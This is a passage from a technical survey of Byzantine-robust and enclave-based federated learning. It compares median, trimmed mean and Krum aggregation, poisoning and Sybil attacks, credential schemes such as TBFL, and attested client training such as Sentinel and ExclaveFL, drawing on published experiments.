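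Then SCRT Labs announced that it would end its support for the network on 1 September 2026 and proposed moving the network's currency to Arbitrum, a different blockchain. The old chain can keep producing blocks as long as validators with two thirds of the stake continue to run it, but SCRT Labs did not guarantee that they would. The Secret Network Foundation opposed the move and, in its *Signaling Proposal* (2026), offered to coordinate maintenance of the old chain, though it admitted that it lacked the full engineering capacity to do so. *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026) scheduled a vote for 11 to 18 August on an upgrade to help maintain the old chain. A federated-learning project that had built on the contract would have had at most a few months to find out whether its aggregator would keep running after SCRT Labs ended its support.

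## Filtering malicious updates inside the enclave

An enclave that runs FedAvg includes malicious updates in the average along with honest ones. To limit the effect of malicious updates, the program inside has to compare the updates with one another, so it needs to read each of them.

The usual ways of hiding updates from a server make filtering impossible or very slow. In Secure Aggregation, each pair of clients shares a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients have the values 1.0 and 9.0 and their mask is 40, the server receives 41 and −31. These add up to the correct total of 10, but the server can't tell that one of the values was unusual. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers, but sorting and comparing them is much harder than adding them. Akram and colleagues mention an earlier blockchain design for running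 a version of Krum under an encryption scheme that supports only addition. The scheme couldn't handle the whole rule, and the design leaked a lot of information to the aggregating nodes.

*Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* proposes a compromise in which clients form random groups, each group averages its updates in secret, and the server filters the group averages. However, one malicious client can spoil its whole group's average. With 20 clients in groups of four, two attackers in different groups can spoil two of the five averages, so 10% of the clients can corrupt 40% of the filter's inputs.

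*ByzSFL* (January 2025) still described existing robust rules as incompatible with encrypted aggregation, and proposed its own protocol for robust encrypted aggregation. *PRoVeFL* (2026) runs two such rules, Krum and trimmed mean, in a private protocol. Because of these cryptographic protocols, an enclave is no longer the only option, but it remains the simplest.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

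Suppose a round has $n$ participants, of whom at most $f$ are malicious. Participant $i$ sends the update $V_i$, a list of $d$ numbers, and $V_{i,j}$ is its value for parameter $j$.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately and takes the middle value:

$$F_j = \mathrm{median}(V_{1,j}, \ldots, V_{n,j})$$

The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, the set $T_j$:

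$$F_j = \frac{1}{n-2f} \sum_{v \in T_j} v$$

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean both need an honest majority, $n > 2f$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of Byzantine clients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both rules. Its trimmed mean sorts the clients' values for each coordinate, drops a fixed fraction (less than one half) from each end, and averages the rest.

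Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues invented, compares whole updates. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours $N(i)$:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

The update with the lowest score becomes the result, and Krum ignores all the others. The proof requires $n > 2f + 2$.

Take a model with a single parameter and five updates, 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 9.0, with $f = 1$. The mean is 2.66, far from the honest clients' average of 1.075. The median is 1.1. The trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 9.0 and gives 1.13, so it loses an honest value along with the malicious one. Krum looks at $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ neighbours for each update:

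| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 and 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 9.0 | 59.29 and 62.41 | 121.70 |

Krum therefore returns 1.0.

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding clients can defeat the simpler rule of picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and one attacker sends 97. The average of these four is 25, so the second attacker sends 25. Its squared distances to the other updates add up to about 6,900, compared with about 9,800 for the honest 1.0, so the rule picks 25. Krum prevents this by leaving the most distant updates out of each update's score. The condition $n > 2f+2$ also ensures that a malicious update always has honest updates among its neighbours, so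 attackers can't get a perfect score just by sending identical copies.

Papers disagree about Krum's limit, partly because they don't all use the same rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adds one more neighbour to the score, which brings the limit to $n > 2f$, the best any rule can achieve. In the example above, this version returns 1.1 instead of 1.0. Krum can also run outside the range its proof covers. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that with $f = 1$ the rule still produces an answer for four clients, but the original guarantee requires at least five.

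### What the guarantees depend on

Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's result points, on average, in roughly the right direction, less than 90 degrees from the true gradient $g$. Having enough honest clients isn't sufficient for this. If $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance between an honest update and $g$, the proof also needs

$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert, \qquad \eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

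For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2. For ten clients and three attackers it is about 9.1, so a typical honest client's error has to be smaller than about a ninth of the gradient. Larger batches reduce the error, but the gradient shrinks as the model approaches its best setting, so the condition will usually fail late in training.

The proof also assumes that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. More recent theory allows honest updates to differ for any reason and asks how much the attackers can exploit the difference. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure a rule $F$ by its worst-case squared error relative to the spread of the honest updates:

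$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F(V_1,\ldots,V_n) - \bar V_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert V_i - \bar V_S \rVert^2}$$

$S$ is the set of honest clients, $\bar V_S$ is the average of their updates, and the worst case covers every possible set of updates. The paper proves that no rule can get $\kappa^*$ below $f/(n-2f)$. With ten participants, this lower bound is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With three attackers, the coefficient for the version of Krum with the extra neighbour lies between 1.33 and 10.2. The paper also gives the first proof that Multi-Krum, a popular variant that averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, is robust. For $m = n - f$, its coefficient lies between 3 and 7.8.

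The spread of the honest updates is in the denominator, so the same $\kappa^*$ allows a larger error when honest clients disagree more. Non-IID data therefore help attackers under any such rule, existing or future.

Adding more clients doesn't solve the problem either. Yin and colleagues consider clients with $N$ examples each, all from the same distribution, where a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious. For a well-behaved class of problems, no method can reduce the error below the order of

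$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

The trimmed mean achieves this, and so does the median if each client has enough data. Adding clients shrinks the second term, but the first stays the same if the attackers' share of clients does not change.

### Tests on Secret Network and in Voltran

Akram and colleagues implemented all three rules in their Secret Network contract and tested them on two tasks. In the first, 10 clients held the records of 2,126 patients among them and trained a small neural network to predict heart arrhythmia, with up to three malicious clients. In the second, 15 clients trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, with up to five malicious clients. Both tasks stayed within Krum's limit on malicious clients. The data were moderately uneven across clients in most tests, and training ran for 100 rounds.

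They tried four attacks:

- **Fall of Empires.** The attackers send $(1-\tau)\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average honest update. With $\tau = 1.5$, this is half the honest update in the opposite direction. As Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, many rules only limit how far the result is from the honest average, and a result can be close to a short vector and still point the wrong way.
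- **A Little Is Enough.** The attackers send $\bar v + \tau\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter. The malicious values stay within the normal spread but all push in a chosen direction.
- **Label flipping.** The attackers replace each label $l$ with $9 - l$, so that a picture of a 2 counts as a 7, and then train normally.
- **Mimic.** The attackers copy one honest client whose updates vary a lot. Every number they send is one that an honest client really computed, but that client now counts several times.

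Krum performed best against Fall of Empires on both tasks. A Little Is Enough and label flipping did little harm under any rule. Trimmed mean did worst against the mimic attack, though it still reached about 90% accuracy on the medical data. The mimic attack was also the hardest to resist on MNIST. Akram and colleagues conclude that Krum is the most suitable of the three rules.

The paper's explanation for Krum's success looks wrong, however. It suggests that changing the sign of an update doesn't affect the Euclidean distances between updates, but if the honest value is 1.0, a value of −1.0 is 2.0 away from it. Krum probably works here because the reversed updates are far from the honest ones and get bad scores.

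The good results against A Little Is Enough may also owe something to the small number of clients. Zhang and colleagues give the usual formula for the size of the shift, in standard deviations. It chooses the largest $z$ for which

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10 clients and three attackers, $z$ is only about 0.18, and for 15 and five it is about 0.52. Akram and colleagues describe $\tau$ only as an attack factor, but if they chose it in this way, the attack was bound to be mild. In Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, which pits 15 attacks against 17 defences, A Little Is Enough was among the most effective model-poisoning attacks on MNIST.

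Krum also weakens privacy in this design. It outputs one client's complete update, and anyone on Secret Network can query the latest global model. If the contract runs Krum as Akram and colleagues define it, it keeps all the updates secret during aggregation and then publishes one of them unchanged. The contract doesn't reveal whose update it was, but an attacker can still try to reconstruct training data from the update. Multi-Krum with a reasonably large $m$ would avoid this.

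Wang and colleagues tested two existing defences in Voltran. The first was the filter from SEAR, an earlier enclave-based system for Byzantine-robust aggregation by Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2022). Wang and colleagues trained a small image network on MNIST digits with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, under no attack, with attackers acting separately and with attackers colluding. The accuracy curves were practically the same as SEAR's.

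The second was CRFL, a defence against backdoors. CRFL limits the size of the model's parameters during training and adds random noise to them. For predictions it uses randomised smoothing, which combines the answers of many noisy copies of the model. A small malicious change then has little chance of altering the combined answer, and CRFL can certify how large a change it withstands. Wang and colleagues ran it in ordinary federated learning and in Voltran:

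| Data and attack rate | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Voltran | Backdoor success, ordinary | Backdoor success, Voltran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | 97.36% | 97.26% | 0.32% | 0.30% |
| MNIST, 40% | 94.09% | 94.37% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10% | 85.38% | 85.29% | 2.93% | 3.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 40% | 84.61% | 84.63% | 3.04% | 3.05% |

These experiments confirm that a defence works as well in an enclave as outside it, as expected when the same program runs on the same inputs. They provide much less evidence about how strong the defences are. The CRFL comparison doesn't include an undefended model, so it doesn't show how many backdoors would have succeeded without CRFL. The SEAR test used only one proportion of attackers, well below half, on an easy task.

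### Judging each client separately

Median, trimmed mean and Krum treat disagreement with the other clients as suspicious. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking each client's update against that client's own data instead. Its system, DiverseFL, still has a central server, but an enclave on that server checks and aggregates the updates.

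Before training, each client sends the enclave a small sample of its data, 1% or 3% in the experiments, with the same mix of labels as the full set. In every round, the enclave trains the current global model on each participant's sample. This gives a guiding update $\tilde\Delta_j$, an estimate of what client $j$ ought to send. When the real update $z_j$ arrives, the enclave accepts it if

$$\tilde\Delta_j \cdot z_j > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5 < \frac{\lVert z_j \rVert}{\lVert \tilde\Delta_j \rVert} < 2$$

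The first condition requires the two updates to point in broadly the same direction, and the second requires them to have similar lengths. The enclave then averages the updates that pass.

Prakash and colleagues tested this with 23 clients and extremely non-IID data. In one MNIST test, five clients trained on flipped labels. The plotted honest clients passed the direction check in all 1,000 rounds, while the three plotted faulty clients passed it only one to three times each. The method doesn't need an honest majority because the enclave checks each client separately. When 17 of the 23 clients sent random noise during training on CIFAR-10, DiverseFL matched an ideal server that knew which clients were faulty. Both reached only 28.5% accuracy, compared with about 81% when five clients were faulty, because each client held a different slice of the classes and removing a client also removes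 its data.

However, DiverseFL is a poor defence against deliberate attackers, and Prakash and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They assume that clients are honest but may suffer hardware or software faults, and that clients send clean samples before training begins. A malicious client could flip the labels in both its sample and its training data. The guiding update would then resemble the malicious one, which would pass the checks. Even with a clean sample, the thresholds allow large deviations from the guiding update. If the guiding update is (1, 0), a client can send (1, 1.7), which has a length of 1.97 and passes both checks, although its larger component points in a direction the attacker chose.

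Filtering updates this way also requires clients to hand over some raw data, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. A hospital and its regulator would have to decide whether putting 1% of its records in an enclave is acceptable. An attacker who broke into that enclave could see patients' records as well as model updates.

FLAI, a protocol from October 2026, asks other participants to judge the updates. Yune and Balan (2026), in *FLAI Protocol*, assign each client a few neighbours with similar profiles, five in their prototype, and change the assignments regularly. Neighbour $j$ gives client $i$ a rating $E_{j \to i}$, and an enclave combines the ratings into a quality score, with weights $w_{ij}$:

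$$Q_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} E_{j \to i}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

It then multiplies several factors into an overall score and uses each client's share of the total as its weight in the average:

$$S_i = (1 + \beta P_i) \cdot C_i \cdot N_i \cdot R_i \cdot Q_i, \qquad w^{(t+1)} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\, w_i^{(t)}}{\sum_i S_i}$$

$C_i$ is the share of all classes that appear in the client's data. $P_i$ measures how promptly the client replied, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. $N_i = \log(1 + n_i)$ increases with the client's number of examples, and $R_i$ is a running average of its past quality scores. A smart contract divides the payment for the round according to the same shares.

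Yune and Balan report that when 20% of clients flipped their labels, the attackers' scores fell by 65% and the model's accuracy by only 1.4%. If all clients would otherwise have had equal scores, the attackers still held about 8% of the total weight. The last step of FLAI is a weighted average, so an attacker with any remaining weight can try to compensate for its lower score by sending a larger update. The enclave checks that inputs are within a permitted range, but Yune and Balan give no results for this attack.

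The evidence for FLAI is thin. Yune works for Balkeum Labs and uses its chief executive's address. The experiments simulated up to 500 clients on ten servers, and the health case study also used simulated data. The paper gives no figure for FedAvg under the same label-flipping attack, so we can't tell from the 1.4% loss how much the scoring helped. It also doesn't explain how neighbours can rate updates that clients encrypt for the enclave. If the neighbours see the updates, FLAI loses some of the enclave's privacy.

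The formula can also underweight clients with unusual data. Other things being equal, a clinic with data on two of ten disease classes gets a fifth of the weight it would get with data on all ten, even if no other clinic has data on those two.

### Small groups with different data

The best recent evidence on realistic non-IID data comes from hospitals, which are among the most likely users of these systems. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules in more than 54,000 training runs on three medical datasets, keeping the real division of patients between institutions. The study has a single author and used simple, mostly linear models, but its many runs and careful controls make it more informative than most tests on artificially divided image datasets.

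With four hospitals and one attacker, Krum's guarantee does not hold, and the trimmed mean is identical to the median because both average the two middle values. With two attackers among the four, none of the rules is valid. Six hospitals are enough for Krum to handle one attacker but not two.

Malkani also measured what the rules cost when nobody attacks. The table gives results with equal weight for each institution and a server that guards against one attacker:

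| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals (accuracy) | Breast cancer, 6 regions (C-index) | Skin lesions, 6 centres (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Krum | not valid | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Multi-Krum | not valid | 81.2 | 48.0 |

With no attackers, Krum, the rule that Akram and colleagues recommend, scored 13 points lower than FedAvg on breast cancer and less than half as high on skin lesions. The breast cancer score is the C-index, which measures how well a model ranks patients by survival. On breast cancer, Krum chose the smallest region, which had 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen all regions equally. The underlying reason, given in *SpectralKrum* (2025), is that Krum's guarantees assume honest updates form a tight cluster. When hospitals differ, the update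 nearest to its neighbours may come from a small hospital whose data don't represent the others.

When one institution attacked, FedAvg lost 8.8 points on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions, averaged over the attacks and the possible attackers. Robust rules reduced the loss to between 1.5 and 5.5 points. On heart disease, however, the unweighted robust rules were about as accurate as FedAvg.

Part of the loss under attack comes from missing the attacking hospital's honest data. Malkani measured this part by repeating each experiment without that hospital. When the largest skin-lesion centre attacked, the median lost 11.3 points, of which 7.5 came from the absence of the centre's honest data and only 3.8 from its malicious updates. Without this control, the median would have looked much weaker than it was.

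Giving larger hospitals more weight, as FedAvg normally does, can be dangerous with a robust rule. The largest skin-lesion centre holds 53.4% of the training images, so a weighted median always picks its value, and the other five centres have practically no influence even when everyone is honest. If the large centre attacks, accuracy falls to about 12%, close to guessing. Trimming or selecting updates with each client counted equally, then applying the weights, is much safer. Malkani assumes that hospitals report their true numbers of examples, but a malicious client could claim more than 50% of the total, and an enclave that receives only updates can't count the images behind them.

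### Attacks designed for the rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can design an update to get past it. Zhang and colleagues describe one such attack on Krum, called the Fang attack. The attackers first use their own clients' honest models to estimate which way each parameter will move. They then build a model that moves every parameter the opposite way by an amount $\lambda$, and search for a $\lambda$ at which Krum still selects the model. If they find none, they add more crafted models so that the malicious update has close neighbours and a better score.

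Clients need to see the source code of an attested program, so a malicious client can read which filtering rule it uses and what value of $f$ it assumes. But the enclave hides the honest updates. In Akram and colleagues' experiments, the Fall of Empires and A Little Is Enough attacks used exact averages or standard deviations of the honest updates. Real attackers would have to estimate these from their own data and from changes in the global model, and their estimates will be better when the clients' data are similar.

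A robust rule can also make a weak attack more harmful. For a single attacker among four or six hospitals, the usual formula for A Little Is Enough gives no shift, so Malkani also tried a fixed shift of one standard deviation. On the heart-disease data, the worst-served honest hospital lost 0.3 points under FedAvg but 9.5 points under the median. The malicious values are not extreme enough to look like outliers, but they change which values are in the middle. The average over all hospitals hides much of this harm, so a group that uses the median should also check the model's accuracy at each hospital.

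### More attackers than expected

All of these rules except the median need a value for $f$ before anyone knows how many clients will attack, a limitation that *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) notes for Krum. If the value is too low, malicious updates can affect the result. Suppose the client that sent 1.3 in the earlier example also sends 9.0, while $f$ is still 1. The trimmed mean drops only one of the two malicious values and returns 3.7. The median is still 1.1, and Krum still returns 1.0. If a third client sends 9.0, the attackers have a majority, and both the median and Krum return 9.0. Setting $f$ high to be safe discards honest updates, since a trimmed mean with ten clients and $f = 4$ uses only two values per parameter.

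The limits on $f$ apply to the updates in each round, so in Akram and colleagues' contract they depend on the buffer size, not the number of authorised clients. Three attackers among ten clients are within Krum's limit, but if the buffer holds five updates and all three attackers submit early, they supply three of the five updates in that round, which is a majority.

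## Checking clients' identity and training

Every robust aggregation rule assumes a limit on the number of malicious clients, but an aggregator can only count accounts. In a Sybil attack, one attacker opens many accounts and sends an update from each. Suppose ten honest hospitals train a model with Krum, which requires $n > 2f + 2$ when $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. If an attacker adds $f$ fake hospitals, $n = 10 + f$, and the condition fails once $f$ reaches 8. With ten fake hospitals, the median also loses the honest majority it needs. An enclave can't prevent this, because a fake client can verify the enclave's attestation and agree on a session key just as a real one does.

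This matters more in smaller systems. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) argues that research on poisoning often assumes unrealistic shares of compromised clients. The objection is fair for a keyboard app on millions of phones, where a 10% share means taking over hundreds of thousands of them. But in a group of ten hospitals with open registration, the attacker needs eight new accounts.

### Deciding who may take part

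The simplest remedy is for an owner to approve each client, as in Akram and colleagues' contract, but then everyone has to trust the owner. Some frameworks also limit how many new clients can join per round, according to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025). This only slows the attacker, who can still match ten honest hospitals after ten rounds by adding one account per round.

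Staking requires each client to pay a deposit, which it loses if it misbehaves. An attacker with ten accounts must pay ten deposits, so the protection depends on how much money the attacker has and on whether misbehaviour can be proved. A robust aggregation rule can only identify unusual updates, and confiscating deposits for those would punish honest clinics with unusual patients. If the contract never confiscates deposits, the attacker gets its money back at the end.

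A third option is to require a credential from an authority that already knows the real participants. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this for hospitals, which need a licence anyway. Their system, TBFL, works as follows:

1. A licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and signs a credential containing the hospital's ledger address, an issue date and an expiry date.
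2. A smart contract verifies the signature and dates, then adds the address to its list of authorised clients.
3. In each round, the hospital trains the model and submits a hash of its update to the contract, which rejects submissions from any other address.
4. The hospital sends the update itself to the aggregator, which uses it only if it matches the hash on the ledger.

The contract accepts a credential only if the authority issued it after both the hospital's last accepted credential and its last revocation. Otherwise, anyone could reinstate a revoked hospital by copying its old credential from the public ledger. The training experiments used a simpler version in which the authority enters approved addresses itself. A separate test covered signed credentials.

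Tertulino and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict deaths in hospital from 546,028 admissions, divided among ten simulated hospitals. In round 10 of 50, between two and fifteen fake hospitals joined, making up 17% to 60% of the participants. In the most realistic attack, the fake hospitals trained normally on real records with reversed labels. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died as more at risk than one who survived (0.5 for random guessing).

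| Defence | 5 fake hospitals (33%) | 10 fake hospitals (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Credentials, then FedAvg | 0.872 | 0.873 |

FoolsGold, an older defence against Sybil attacks, gives less weight to clients whose past updates resemble one another. It did well here because the fake hospitals were all learning the same wrong labels. But when five fake hospitals sent a shared random vector, each with its own added noise, their updates were less alike than those of the honest hospitals. By round 26 FoolsGold had given all the weight to the fake hospitals, and the AUC fell to 0.464.

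The contract rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake hospitals, but Tertulino and colleagues note that this result holds by construction, since the contract rejects every address that isn't on the list. The tests with authorised hospitals are more informative. With credentials and FedAvg, the average AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.746 when the largest real hospital reversed its own labels, and to 0.411 when the two largest did so. With the median in place of FedAvg, it stayed at about 0.89 in both cases. Credentials and a robust rule therefore work best together, though the ten "hospitals" were a statistical division of one hospital system's records, and the attackers only reversed labels.

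The scheme relies completely on the authority. If it licenses fictitious hospitals, the Sybil attack works again, although the ledger shows whom the authority authorised. Each hospital also gets its own credential even if several have the same owner, so a company that owned six of the ten hospitals would have six genuine credentials and a majority.

The same authority could keep out fake hospitals equally well without a ledger, at almost no cost, by issuing ordinary digital certificates for the aggregator to check. The ledger adds a record that every member can inspect without having to trust the aggregator's logs. Tertulino and colleagues estimate that it costs $28 per round for ten hospitals on Ethereum and $0.14 on Arbitrum. They assume the aggregator is honest and leave the use of an enclave for future work. In the designs covered earlier, the attested program could check the credentials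 itself.

### Recording the training on the client

A client with a genuine credential can still invent its update. Hardware on the client can make this harder by showing that the update came from the agreed training program. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, which does this for small devices. Sentinel runs the training outside the TEE and only a recorder inside it, so the whole model doesn't have to fit in protected memory.

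Before training starts, the task owner adds instructions to the program that report its progress to the recorder. This is called instrumentation. The recorder then collects two kinds of evidence:

- **Control flow**, the order in which the program executes its parts. The recorder logs jumps, function calls, returns and branches. If malware diverts the program to a different optimiser, the log no longer matches the expected path.
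- **Critical variables.** The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay unchanged during training. The weights, gradients and loss do change, but only the proper steps may change them. New weights, for example, must come from the optimiser.

At the start of each round the server sends client $i$ the global model and a fresh random number $ch_i$, the challenge. After training, the TEE signs a hash of the control-flow log $CF_i$, the variable log $CV_i$, the update $\delta_i$ and the challenge:

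$$\sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk_i}\big(H(CF_i, CV_i, \delta_i, ch_i)\big)$$

The key $sk_i$ stays in the TEE. The server checks the signature and compares both logs with what the program should have done. It aggregates the update only if everything matches. The challenge prevents a client from reusing a valid report from an earlier round.

On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 8.7% to 20% slower and increased memory use by at most 1%. The server needed about 2 to 6 milliseconds to check a report, so checking 100 clients would take under a second. The size of the logs may be a bigger problem for large datasets. For a small image network, the logs grew in proportion to the number of images, reaching 119 KB for 256 images. At that rate, five passes over 10,000 images would produce about 23 MB of logs per round.

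Zhang, Jin and colleagues also simulated 100 clients under attack. In a backdoor test on CIFAR-10, each client had only half of the classes. The backdoor worked on 38.5% of inputs containing the trigger under FedAvg, 59.5% under the median and 99.9% under Krum, which the attack was designed to defeat. With Sentinel, the backdoor never worked and the model's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 63.5% for FedAvg. However, all the attacks diverted the program or replaced its results, which is the kind of tampering Sentinel checks for.

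The paper also says that Sentinel had the highest accuracy under attacks meant only to damage the model, but its figures don't support this. It reports 88.5% for Krum on CIFAR-10, where no other method gets above 70%. That number is probably a mistake, but on another test the median, the trimmed mean and a third robust rule also scored slightly higher than Sentinel.

A more basic limitation is that Sentinel trusts the privileged software that enforces the instrumentation. This is reasonable if the attacker is malware on a drone or sensor that its owner wants to protect, but much less so if the attacker is a hospital's own administrator, who controls the privileged software.

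### Integrity without secrecy

A client could instead run the whole training program in an enclave. But *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) points out a weakness in the usual way of doing this. The server checks the enclave once, agrees on a key with it and then accepts any message encrypted with that key. The client's owner controls the machine and may be able to learn the key through a side channel, such as the pattern of the enclave's memory accesses. The owner can then send any update, and the server will accept it as coming from the enclave.

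The client already has its own data and the global model, so little in an enclave on the client needs to be hidden from the client's owner. They therefore propose an exclave, which protects a program from interference but not from observation. The only secret is the key that signs attestations, and a separate security processor keeps it, so software on the main processor can never access it.

ExclaveFL runs each task, such as training, adding noise for privacy or aggregating, in its own exclave. Each run produces a signed record $v = (\mathit{in}, \mathit{code}, \mathit{out})$ with hashes of the inputs, the program and the outputs. An auditor links record $v_y$ to an earlier record $v_x$ if

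$$v_y.\mathit{in} \cap v_x.\mathit{out} \neq \emptyset,$$

that is, if something that went into one task came out of the other. The links should form a complete graph of the training, from the datasets to the final model. If a client alters its update on the way to the aggregator, the hashes differ and a link is missing. If it skips the noise, the graph has the wrong shape. The same audit shows whether the aggregator left out a client.

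Before training, each client also commits to its dataset by publishing a hash that covers every block of the data. The hash includes a random value so that it reveals nothing about the data. Changing a single record later would change the hash.

In tests with four clients on AMD servers, ExclaveFL reduced training speed by 5% to 11%. Running each client in an ordinary TEE for whole virtual machines reduced it by 1% to 7%. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, the auditor would need 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage. Guo and colleagues' first version, from December 2024, put the records on a public ledger. The current version, from November 2026, uses an untrusted storage service, because the signatures reveal any tampering and a withheld record leaves a gap in the graph.

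True exclaves don't exist yet, because they need firmware changes that only AMD can make. The prototype imitates the security processor with software on the main processor, so the signing key is still somewhat exposed to side channels. ExclaveFL also detects cheating but doesn't prevent it. If the audit happens after training, the group may have to discard the model and start again, whereas Sentinel's server rejects a bad report before aggregation.

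Secrecy still matters at the aggregator, because it handles other people's updates. Guo and colleagues rely on added noise to protect the updates, and suggest Secure Aggregation as an option. A natural design would combine exclaves on the clients with an ordinary enclave for aggregation.

### Faithful training on false data

A hospital that labels sick patients as healthy and then runs the agreed program correctly will pass every check in Sentinel and ExclaveFL. Guo and colleagues state that they do not try to detect data poisoned before training. An exclave can prove that a client ran a filter on its data, but this helps only if the filter can detect the false records.

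In some settings, false data can do as much harm as invented updates. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied a form of federated learning that gives each client a personal model as well as the shared one. They proved that, for convex problems (roughly, those whose error has a single valley), if an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending gradients that settle over time, then some dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker wants, and vice versa. An attacker who uses such a dataset can reveal all of it and prove that it did the computations correctly.

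The evidence is more mixed for neural networks, which aren't convex. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) took harmful gradients and searched for pictures that would produce them. With plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent, poisoning 1% of the data ruined three of four training runs on CIFAR-10. With the Adam optimiser, which rescales each step, the attack only slowed training and lowered accuracy somewhat. False data generally do less harm than false gradients, since the attacker can adjust only the 3,072 numbers in each picture instead of every parameter of the network. The attack also needs new pictures at every step, which ExclaveFL's dataset commitment would expose. Sentinel keeps the data fixed during a round but describes no commitment across rounds.

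Attested training can also change which aggregation rule is best. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider clients that have false labels but follow the protocol exactly. If each poisoned gradient is within a distance $A$ of the honest average $\bar g$, and a share $\delta$ of $n$ equally weighted clients is poisoned, the plain average satisfies

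$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \bar g \right\rVert \le \delta A.$$

With two poisoned clients out of ten, the error is at most a fifth of $A$, but it has no such limit if a client can invent its update. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging does better than the leading robust rules when clients' data differ enough, because non-IID data weaken those rules.

This seems to contradict the hospital experiment, where the median resisted reversed labels and FedAvg didn't. But the attackers there were the largest hospitals, which FedAvg weighted most heavily, while Peng and colleagues assume that all clients have equal amounts of data. A group with attested clients should probably test both rules on its own data before choosing one, and limit the weight of its largest members.

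### What still needs filtering, and the price of client hardware

| Attack | Verified credentials | Attested training |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker with many accounts | Stop it if the authority is honest | Makes it dearer if each device counts only once |
| An invented, enlarged or copied update | No effect | Stops it |
| Changing the data between rounds | No effect | Exposes it if the client committed to a dataset |
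| Claiming too many examples | No effect | The program can count records, but the client can duplicate them |
| False data or labels from the start | No effect | No effect |

Attested training therefore prevents the usual forms of A Little Is Enough, Fall of Empires and the mimic attack, in which the attacker calculates or copies an update directly. Filtering is still needed to deal with false data and labels, and with honest mistakes in the records.

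The main drawback of attested training is that every client needs suitable hardware, whereas in Voltran only the aggregating machines do. Sentinel needs a device with a TEE that can run the recorder. ExclaveFL needs recent AMD servers, and its language-model tests also used an Nvidia H100 graphics processor for each client. A hospital without such a server could rent one, but an exclave doesn't guarantee that data stays hidden from whoever operates the machine, so the hospital would have to trust the cloud company with its patients' records. If the group excludes the hospital instead, it loses the hospital's data, and in Malkani's experiments such a loss sometimes reduced accuracy more than the malicious updates did.

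## Splitting aggregation across several enclaves

In designs like Voltran, the aggregating enclaves have to process every participant's update, and on older SGX hardware the updates often don't fit in enclave memory. Wang and colleagues tested Voltran with ResNet18, an image-recognition network whose updates take 42.64 MB each. Fifty updates total 2,132 MB, so a 128 MB enclave would have to load them in at least 17 batches. A single update for BERT, a language model, takes 390 MB, which is already too big for the enclave.

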